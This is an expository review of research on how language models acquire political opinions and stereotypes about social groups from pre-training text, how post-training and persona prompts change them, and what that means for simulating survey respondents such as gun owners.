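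The same difficulty affects the post-training rows. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data lean much further left than its pre-training data, and the match rises slightly, from 0.92 to 0.96. But the two kinds of data lean the same way on all eight issues, so a model that had learned its opinions entirely in pre-training would match both. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) found no significant correlation between models' opinions on Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. The two results are compatible if the opinions come mainly from pre-training. They could also differ because Ceron and colleagues measured broad policy directions, while Xu and colleagues asked about particular legal disputes.

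Another objection is that language models did the labelling. In a test on news articles, the classifier wrongly gave 14 percent of the neutral ones a political label. Most web pages are easier to recognise as neutral, but even a low error rate matters because only 6 percent of the Dolma 3 sample received a political label. If the classifier mislabelled 2 percent of the neutral documents, about a third of those labelled political would be neutral.

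There are good replies to this objection. When the researchers counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, without the classifier, they found the same imbalance in three of the four pre-training datasets. The classifier also missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Random labelling errors would normally weaken the correlation between text and model. Only a bias shared by the labelling model and the tested models could strengthen it, and this remains possible.

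### Changing the text

To show that text causes a model's opinions, researchers have to change the text it is trained on. In an early experiment, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained models further on partisan text and traced the effects on the models' political opinions and, in turn, on their mistakes in detecting hate speech and misinformation.

A newer experiment has better controls. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained little Chinese, and continued pre-training separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was news articles that the government had scripted, the second was unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and the third was a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then compared each new model's answers about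 China's leaders and institutions with those of the original.

After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, compared with about half if the articles had no effect. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The comparison with unscripted articles suggests that the wording of the scripted news had an effect beyond that of its language and subject matter.

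The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on unscripted news called the country a hybrid. The one trained on scripted news rejected the description "autocracy" and referred to a "people's democracy".

Articles added in extra training at the end probably influence a model more than the same articles would if scattered through trillions of words, and Waight and colleagues call the experiment an imperfect approximation. But such articles are common in real training data. In one widely used collection, 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated news, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

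Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from this news 3 to 10 percent of the time, a sign that their training data included it. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete the phrases substantially more often.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* provides a smaller piece of evidence, on gender. Seven of the eight models skewed more male when writing media content than when answering direct questions, though one of these shifts was not significant. The exception was UlizaLlama3, which was fine-tuned on Swahili conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers. It shifted 0.26 towards women on a scale from −2 (male) to 2 (female), while N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same base architecture, shifted 0.75 towards men. This was not a controlled experiment, and UlizaLlama3's shift was only borderline significant,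 but the result is what the second premise predicts.

These results are strong evidence that models absorb opinions and associations from text. But Waight and colleagues studied views of a government, and an equivalent experiment on the portrayal of a social group would be more relevant.

### Where text and world disagree

The third premise is easiest to test where the truth is obvious, as with the colours of everyday objects. Readers know that bananas are yellow, so writers have more reason to mention a banana's colour when it is green or brown. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared models' guesses about colours with text and with human judgments. The guesses correlated more strongly with the text. On average, the models amplified this reporting bias by about 5 percent for objects with one typical colour and 6 percent for objects with several.

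Shwartz and Choi had found more mixed results in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). Models were better than simple counts of the text at recognising common things that people rarely mention, but they overestimated how common very rare things are. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) tested colours again with much larger models, which came closer to human judgments. So a model can correct some of the reporting bias in its text, presumably because other passages imply the truth. For example, a text that never calls a banana yellow may still compare a yellow car to a banana.

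Groups of people are harder to test, because researchers need measurements of the text, the model and the world. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, obtained all three for diseases. They counted how often words for 89 diseases appeared near words for racial and gender groups in The Pile. They also measured how models scored sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", using ten templates. Official US health data gave comparable real rates for only 15 of the diseases.

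Two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on The Pile, so no other training text could affect the comparison. For each disease, the researchers ranked the groups by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of groups, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

The models' rankings had a τ near zero with the real rates at every size. They usually matched The Pile better than the real rates, especially for gender. This supports the third premise, but several details do not. For race, the top group in the model often differed from the top group in The Pile. The models ranked Hispanic people second from the bottom for almost every disease, while The Pile ranked Indigenous people there for 86 of the 89. For gender, larger models matched The Pile less closely than smaller ones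 did, but they came no closer to the real rates.

Part of the mismatch with reality may arise because the test sentence and the health data concern different probabilities. "Diabetes patients are usually white" is a claim about P(white | diabetes), the share of patients who are white, while the health data give P(diabetes | white), the share of white people who have diabetes. Suppose 10 percent of white people and 15 percent of Indigenous people have a disease, and the two groups make up 60 percent and 1 percent of the population. White patients then outnumber Indigenous patients by 40 to 1, even though the rate is higher among Indigenous people. A model that ranked white people first would be right about the patients, but the *Cross-Care* comparison would count it as wrong.

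The researchers also could not separate "white" as a race from phrases like "white blood cells", which must be common near the names of diseases. The gender results avoid most of these problems and are the best evidence in *Cross-Care* that the models did not follow real-world disease rates. Men and women are about equally numerous, so the sex with the higher rate of a disease usually also has more patients. With only two groups to rank, a τ near zero means that the models picked the right sex for about half of the 15 diseases, which is no better than chance.

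### Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues made a similar three-way comparison for political opinions. They used a survey in which between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans gave their views on each of 32 Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. In a case about whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the pandemic, 54 percent of all respondents agreed with the Court, compared with 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats.

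Eight models each answered the same questions 30 times. The researchers then searched five training datasets for keywords from each case. For a case on lethal injection, the search found 206 documents in Dolma, an earlier version of the data behind OLMo 3. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision.

Only the two OLMo models were trained on exactly the text that the researchers searched. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, and matched it significantly better than they matched the public, Democrats, Republicans or the Court. This comparison supports the third premise more clearly than any of the others, since it covers more issues than the study by Ceron and colleagues and includes a survey. Still, the text accounts for about 40 percent of the variation across cases in one model's answers (0.63²) and about a third in the other's.

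Results for the other models are less clear. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats in the survey, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It had also rated the documents, so its own leanings may have influenced both sides of the comparison. T0's answers correlated significantly only with the general public's. BLOOMZ, which was trained on many languages, did not match any of the three English datasets that most other models matched.

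GPT-4o was significantly closer to several datasets than to any group of people. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data, which may include similar web pages. But as with the policy issues, a model can match a dataset without having learned from it.

### Women, men and age

The evidence on age is about a trait of group members rather than an opinion, so it comes closer to a prior. Guilbeault and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-2 Large associated 3,495 social categories, from "intern" to "chairman of the board", with men rather than women and with age rather than youth. The two associations correlated at 0.87, and eight other models showed the same pattern. In census data from the past decade, however, the share of women in an occupation did not correlate with its median age.

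The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. The age gap is in the same direction as in the images and text, but it is much smaller than the 6.5-year gap among celebrities on IMDb.

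However, the study does not measure the text independently of the models. Guilbeault and colleagues assume the second premise when they treat the associations in GPT-2 as a record of the text it learned from. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) does the same with 12 models. In these models, abstract words such as "justice" have slightly more masculine associations than concrete ones, with an average correlation of −0.17 between masculinity and concreteness.

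Their analysis of images suggests how such a link could arise without anyone believing in it. Pictures for abstract words contain people more often, because there is no object to show, and most people in online pictures are men, so "justice" appears alongside men. Similarly, if articles call someone a gun owner mainly when the topic is politics, and articles about politics mention parties, "gun owner" will appear near "Republican" more often than the share of gun owners who are Republicans would justify.

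GPT-2's associations also predicted the real ages of men and women in different occupations. A model that has learned the exaggerated pattern in its training text may therefore have learned the accurate one as well.

### Opinions about policy and beliefs about groups

Most comparisons between text and models concern the models' own opinions, not their estimates of what a group's members think. A dataset's skew on a policy can be independent of its skew in portraying a group. For example, a left-leaning columnist and a right-leaning one may both describe gun owners as opponents of every restriction, the first to criticise them and the second to praise them. Replacing all the first columnist's articles with the second's would completely change the dataset's stance but leave its portrait of gun owners the same. The left-leaning imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found therefore cannot by itself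 explain a caricature of gun owners.

Training works the same way whether a sentence expresses an opinion or describes a person. It would be surprising if scripted news could change a model's view of a government while thousands of articles about armed suspects had no effect on its beliefs about gun owners. An effect on beliefs about groups is therefore likely, but its size has to be measured in studies of groups, and there are few of those.

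### Survey reports are text too

The strongest objection to the third premise is that accurate statistics are also part of the training text. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, researchers asked models who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks. The answers of five general-purpose models correlated with those of people in the same country at 0.81 on average. People's answers are not official statistics, but those of the 30 American respondents correlated at 0.95 with labour data across 12 occupations.

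When the same models wrote scripts and other media content about someone doing these tasks, their output matched the survey less closely, and men's share rose from 44 to 66 percent. In films and television it is about 75 percent. Men's share of cooks rose from 16 to 79 percent. The researchers had to convert answers such as "most often done by men" into percentages, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. With English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria, the change was small and not significant.

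So the same model can follow the world in one task and the media in another. This makes sense if the prompt determines which kind of document the model continues, as in the theory of Xie and colleagues. Their formula gave a prior of 73 percent Republican for gun owners in an invented mix of campaign coverage, hunting magazines and court reports. Suppose a question about percentages makes the model assign a probability of 0.8 to continuing a survey report and 0.2 to continuing the original mix. If survey reports put the share at 69 percent, the answer becomes 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.73, or 70 percent. If a request for a thriller instead makes the model assign the 0.8 to fiction in which 95 percent of gun owners are Republicans, the figure is 91 percent.

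On this view, the third premise should be the narrower claim that a model follows the part of its training text that the prompt resembles. If that part consists of surveys, the model may be accurate.

But published figures do not guarantee accuracy, even when someone asks for them directly. GPT-3.5's estimates of the gap between Republicans and Democrats were on average more than three times too large, although the survey they should have matched had been public for decades. Health statistics for common diseases are also widely available, but they did not help the models in *Cross-Care*. To answer accurately, a model has to learn the figure, connect it with the question and give it more weight than the many more vivid passages that suggest a different answer.

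Gun owners are a good test case because both kinds of text exist in large amounts. Researchers could adapt the experiment on Chinese news by continuing to pre-train two copies of an open model, each on a different set of articles about gun owners. The sets would match in topic, date and political stance, but 69 percent of the owners would be Republicans in one and 95 percent in the other. Researchers would then prompt each model to estimate the Republican share of gun owners and to write several hundred short stories about a gun owner.

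The researchers would then repeat the training with Pew's reports added to both sets. If the second model still filled its stories with Republicans but now stated a figure near 69 percent, its answers would reflect the real population even though its stories still reflected the skew of the training text. If the stated figure and the share of Republicans in its stories both stayed near 95 percent, the third premise would hold for gun owners even when the correct statistics were available.

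## What post-training and added detail change

Caricatures may come from web text, or they may appear only when post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Researchers can test the second explanation by comparing open models before and after post-training.

Researchers studying post-training have to measure several effects separately. After post-training, a model might stop calling gun owners angry, favour gun laws more in its own answers, and give the same answer for every gun owner it plays. All of this could happen without changing its estimate of how many gun owners are Republicans.

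### When stereotypes appear in training

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, ran the matched-sentence tests StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs on more than 780 saved versions of open models from different points in training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypical sentences rose fastest in the first 7 percent of pre-training, while the model was learning basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through post-training, with small shifts for some kinds of stereotype.

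The researchers also checked whether these preferences followed the training text. For pairs of words, they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The association between two words is the natural logarithm of how often they occur together relative to chance, so it is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts. Suppose "gun owner" occurs near "angry" five times as often as chance predicts and near "calm" twice as often (the numbers are invented). The logarithms are 1.61 and 0.69, so the text favours "angry" by 0.92. The more the text favoured a stereotype, the more the models tended to favour it, even after a correction for word frequency. This link was absent before training, was consistently significant from step 2,000, and remained after post-training.

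This is the best evidence against the rival explanation, because the associations existed long before post-training began. But the tests measure only which of two sentences a model prefers, so its descriptions could become far more uniform without changing its score.

A model's stereotype scores also depend on more than its training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten training runs of one small model that differed only in their random seed. The overall scores were similar, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points.

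### Fewer negative statements

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts based on racial stereotypes. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Others asked the model to pair such words itself. Post-training cut agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6 to 8.1 percent but raised the share of stereotypical pairings from 64.1 to 91.4 percent.

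The increase does not necessarily mean that the model's view of Black people got worse. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and the post-trained model scored almost the same, 93.6 percent, when the prompt presented them as colours. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure was 38.5 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. The base model's 49.6 percent could also mean that it did not understand the task and was guessing.

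Sun and colleagues argue that safety training works only when the model recognises that a prompt is about race. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by changing its internal activity so that it treated the two words as races. The share of stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent, still a large majority. The remedy requires access to the model's internals.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites research in which post-training suppressed open stereotyping but left the underlying associations intact. A chatbot that refuses to call gun owners dangerous might still make them the villains of its stories. Post-training can also make a bias worse. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that an OLMo model's age bias in a hiring task grew significantly during fine-tuning on example answers and hardly changed in later stages.

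### A different default opinion

Stanford HAI's OpinionQA research provided early evidence that post-training changes a model's own opinions. Santurkar and colleagues scored how similar a model's answers were to a group's, from 0 to 1. OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberals (0.774) and very conservative people (0.772) almost equally well. The scores for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, fell to 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people.

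The tuned model was therefore closer to liberals than to very conservative people, but it matched both groups less well than davinci did. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99 percent, and no large group agrees that strongly on most questions. AI21 Labs' tuned model stayed close to the base models, so human feedback does not always have this effect.

A model's default opinion can also influence the answers it gives when playing a persona. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested models with 20,000 personas from an American collection, and most of the answers were still left-wing and libertarian. Larger models produced a wider spread of answers. A shift to the left would make Republican gun owners too moderate, so it cannot explain a caricature of them as extreme conservatives, but it could contribute to a caricature of Democrats.

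### A narrower range of answers

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three open models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The groups included Democrats, Republicans, very conservative people and Protestants. In one task, the models answered as individual members of a group in their own words, and another model matched each reply to a survey option. In the other task, the models stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The error is again the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey.

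| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Error when playing individuals | 25–27% | 37–46% |
| Error when stating percentages | 22–28% | 19–29% |
| Simulated difference between groups, relative to the real one | 0.7 | 2.0–2.2 |

In the last row, only the post-trained models exaggerated. This seems to support the rival explanation, but a narrower range of answers could produce the same result even if the model's prior were exactly right. Suppose a model's prior correctly puts support for a ban on assault-style weapons at 43 percent among gun owners and 77 percent among non-owners, and post-training makes likely answers more likely by cubing each probability and rescaling. Support among simulated owners becomes 0.43³/(0.43³ + 0.57³) = 30 percent, and among non-owners it becomes 97 percent. The gap grows from 34 to 67 points, about twice its real size.

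The small differences in the base models could have an equally simple cause. If a model ignored the group in 30 percent of its answers and replied as an average adult, every gap would shrink to 70 percent of its real size.

There is direct evidence that the range narrowed. The post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, measured by shared word pairs, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5. However, the prompts may have contributed to the exaggeration. Base models continued an interview in which the participant had already mentioned the group, while post-trained models were told to simulate a member. Interview formats reduced stereotyping in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, so the comparison probably favours the base models.

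The rival explanation is partly right. The associations come from pre-training, and post-training can turn them into caricatures by making a group's members answer alike. A researcher who wants simulated gun owners to give varied answers might do better with a base model, while one who wants percentages might do better with a post-trained model. But companies do not release the base versions of their leading models, and nobody has shown that the advantage holds for those models or for questions about guns.

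### Opinions that are unusual for a group

Users cannot undo post-training, but they can add facts about the person to the prompt. In theory, these facts should override the model's prior about the group. If the prompt says that a gun owner supports a ban on high-capacity magazines, most gun owners' views on the ban should no longer matter.

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested this with personas whose opinions are unusual for their group, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. Such people are common. In a Pew survey, 44.5 percent of liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

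Seven models wrote statements for personas that combined a group with an opinion, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported that opinion. For political opinions, 91.6 percent of statements did so when the prompt gave only the opinion, and 92.5 percent did when it added a group in which the opinion is common. When it added a group in which the opinion is rare, the rate fell to 75.9 percent. The group label therefore seems to have overridden the stated opinion in about one statement in six. The drop was smaller for opinions about race and gender.

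All seven models are now old, and none of the 60 opinions concerned guns. The unusual personas had lower exaggeration scores than the typical ones (0.114 versus 0.146), though their statements were slightly less varied. Models tuned on human feedback followed the stated opinion more often than those fine-tuned only on example answers, but they expressed a narrower range of views.

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) trained small additions to three open models to help them retain unusual opinions. Accuracy on Pew questions rose from about 28 percent to between 38 and 41 percent. Part of this gain may be unrelated to unusual people. With a plain prompt, all three models scored exactly 13.8 percent on politics and 24.5 percent on journalism, probably because they gave the same answers whatever the persona. The accuracy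 figures also combine typical and unusual opinions, so they do not show how much the method helps with the unusual ones.

Given a person's own words, a model can rely even less on the person's group. When GPT-4o mini used a participant's earlier answers in Zhao and colleagues' image experiment, its predictions were nearly as similar between groups as within them, correctly reflecting how little the groups differed.

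### Survey answers turned into instructions

True facts about a person can also strengthen a caricature. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* built personas from people's answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. The personas included demographics, interests, ideology, party, past vote, and lists of things the person loved (rated 90 or more on a scale of 0 to 100) or hated (rated 10 or less).

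The researchers then had models rate the two parties as each persona and subtracted the rating of the opposing party from the rating of the persona's own party. With the full personas, the average difference was 15 points larger than among the real respondents. Without the love and hate lists, the difference matched the survey figure. When the researchers also removed party identification and past vote, it fell below that figure.

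Turning ratings into lists removes information about degree. If a respondent rates her own party 90 and the other 10, her persona records only that she loves one and hates the other. A model could reasonably answer 100 and 0, which widens the gap from 80 points to 100. Similarly, a gun owner who rated the National Rifle Association 92 would be described as someone who loves it, and the model might bring this up whether or not it was relevant.

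The personas remained inaccurate in other ways after the researchers removed the lists. Simulated partisans called all members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean until the researchers also removed party identification. Without any partisan statements, 46 percent of simulated Democrats were willing to follow a Republican on social media, whereas 33 percent of liberals in Twitter data from 2012 followed conservatives. No version matched every benchmark. Adding a statement that the persona loved or hated soccer did not reduce political polarization.

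### Persona collapse

Longer profiles do not guarantee a realistic population either. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight post-trained models profiles of 1,144 invented people, each with 26 attributes, and compared the models' answers to a personality test with those of 2,058 real Americans. They call it "persona collapse" when a simulated population loses the variety present in its profiles.

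The models that followed the assigned profiles most closely produced the populations most polarized in personality. Xiao and colleagues measured how closely each model followed the profiles by the rank correlation between a trait's assigned level (low, neutral or high) and the test score. Every model with a correlation above 0.9 separated profiles with high and low levels of a trait by more than 6 standard deviations. Qwen3-32B had the highest correlation, 0.94, and separated them by 13.7 standard deviations.

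A model can easily keep the levels in order and score well by pushing them to opposite ends of the scale. If people with a high level average 4.8 out of 5, those with a low level average 1.2, and the standard deviation within each level is 0.3, the two groups are 12 standard deviations apart. Real group differences in personality are usually below 0.5 standard deviations, although people chosen for opposite levels of a trait should differ more than, for example, men and women. Even so, groups 13.7 standard deviations apart would have practically no overlap.

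Other group differences nearly disappeared. Political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in the models' moral judgments, although the study had no human judgments for comparison. When the simulated people introduced themselves, they mentioned their gender 89 percent of the time and their social class only 23 percent.

Extra training in playing characters made the collapse worse. For a Llama model, the share of real people with a similar simulated person fell from 47 to 16 percent, and 84 percent of the model's answers were the neutral option. The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether ordinary post-training caused the original collapse.

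### Why detail can erase a group difference

Researchers who simulate people therefore face a trade-off. Short demographic personas can produce stereotypes, while long ones can produce unrealistic people, as *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) also notes. In the research on Cultural Divergence Preservation, models exaggerated national differences when prompts gave only a country, and detailed personas shrank those differences.

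With a bare label, the model has only one fact to work with. If it always gives the most likely answer, every gun owner opposes a ban on assault-style weapons. Adding a job, a hobby and a family gives it other facts to respond to, and the label loses influence. In the extreme case, the model ignores the label and responds only to the details, so the average for a group is

P(answer | group) = Σ P(answer | detail) × P(detail | group), summed over all the details.

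A group difference then remains only if the details differ between the groups. For example, Pew found that 49 percent of gun owners and 10 percent of non-owners say that all or most of their friends own guns. Suppose a model gives people with such friends a 35 percent chance of supporting the ban and everyone else a 75 percent chance (both numbers are invented). If the personas have such friends at the rates Pew found, 55 percent of owners and 71 percent of non-owners support the ban. If the researcher instead gives both groups such friends at the national rate of about 22 percent, support is 66 percent in both groups.

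Added details therefore need to be relevant to the question and as common in the simulated group as in the real one. Unrelated hobbies can weaken the effect of the group label without adding useful information. But finding out which details matter, and how common they are, requires the kind of survey the simulation was supposed to replace.

### Stable differences between individuals

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tried to add relevant differences without interviewing anyone. They first gave three models personas with an age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and compared the answers with US surveys. One survey covered crime and guns, though the personas did not include gun ownership.

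| | Simulated figure relative to the human one |
|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–2.2 |
| Spread within parties | 0.4–0.9 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5–7.6 |
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.6–4.6 |

The simulated parties were too far apart and too uniform. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, had the largest errors on every measure.

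Common remedies include raising the temperature, telling the model to hold mixed views, and adding a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these mainly make each simulated person's answers more random. If half the variance in each answer is noise, a correlation of 0.6 between opinions on guns and on health care appears as 0.3, which might match the human figure. But a simulated person's answers to the same question asked twice would correlate at only 0.5. With these remedies, people simulated by Qwen3.8-27B switched sides on 15 to 18 percent of questions when asked again. Real people did so on 8 percent after ten days.

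The researchers' alternative adds stable differences by giving each persona a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and departures from the party's usual position on particular issues. For example, a Republican gun owner might be more liberal on guns than most people who share his politics. Personas with little interest in politics depart on more issues, as political scientists have found among real voters.

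With Qwen, these personas switched sides on 7 percent of questions. For each of two open models on each of three surveys, they also reproduced the correlations between opinions better than any other equally consistent method. Replacing the political details with hobbies and daily routines removed the benefit, which suggests that it did not come from the length of the profile.

The method has limits. In the main comparison, the researchers adjusted the answers to match real survey results for each party. This adjustment alone removes the excess gap between the parties, so removing it is not a benefit of the new personas. The adjustment is impossible for questions no pollster has asked. Researchers must also name every issue in advance. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the simple instruction to hold mixed views worked better than the new personas after the same adjustment. Because the departures are random,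 the method cannot predict which particular Republicans support a gun law.

### Interviews and changing situations

Interviews can provide the individual facts that random details cannot. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from a company that builds simulated audiences, describes research that simulated 1,052 people using two-hour interviews with them. The simulated people matched their real counterparts' answers about 85 percent as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. Accuracy also differed less between groups than it did with demographic prompts. But in another project that simulated specific individuals, the simulated responses to new material correlated at only about 0.20 with the real ones and varied too little. Interviews are also expensive, and a researcher who can interview a gun owner for two hours could ask about gun laws directly.

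Even a persona based on an interview stays the same in every situation. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that this is a mistake because people behave differently depending on which of their identities a situation brings out. A gun owner might discuss gun laws as a hunter among friends and as a parent at a school meeting. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that fixed personas cannot reproduce how particular people react to particular situations, however long the profile is. The result depends on those assumptions, since a profile could in principle describe how someone behaves in each setting.

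Their own system chooses an identity for each situation before the model responds. In a test on Reddit posts, it came closer than fixed personas to the real amount of variation across situations. It did not reproduce the main finding of a survey about clinical trial advertisements, that the most effective theme depended on how much a person trusted the healthcare system. The systems they tested captured little, if any, of how specific individuals react to specific situations.
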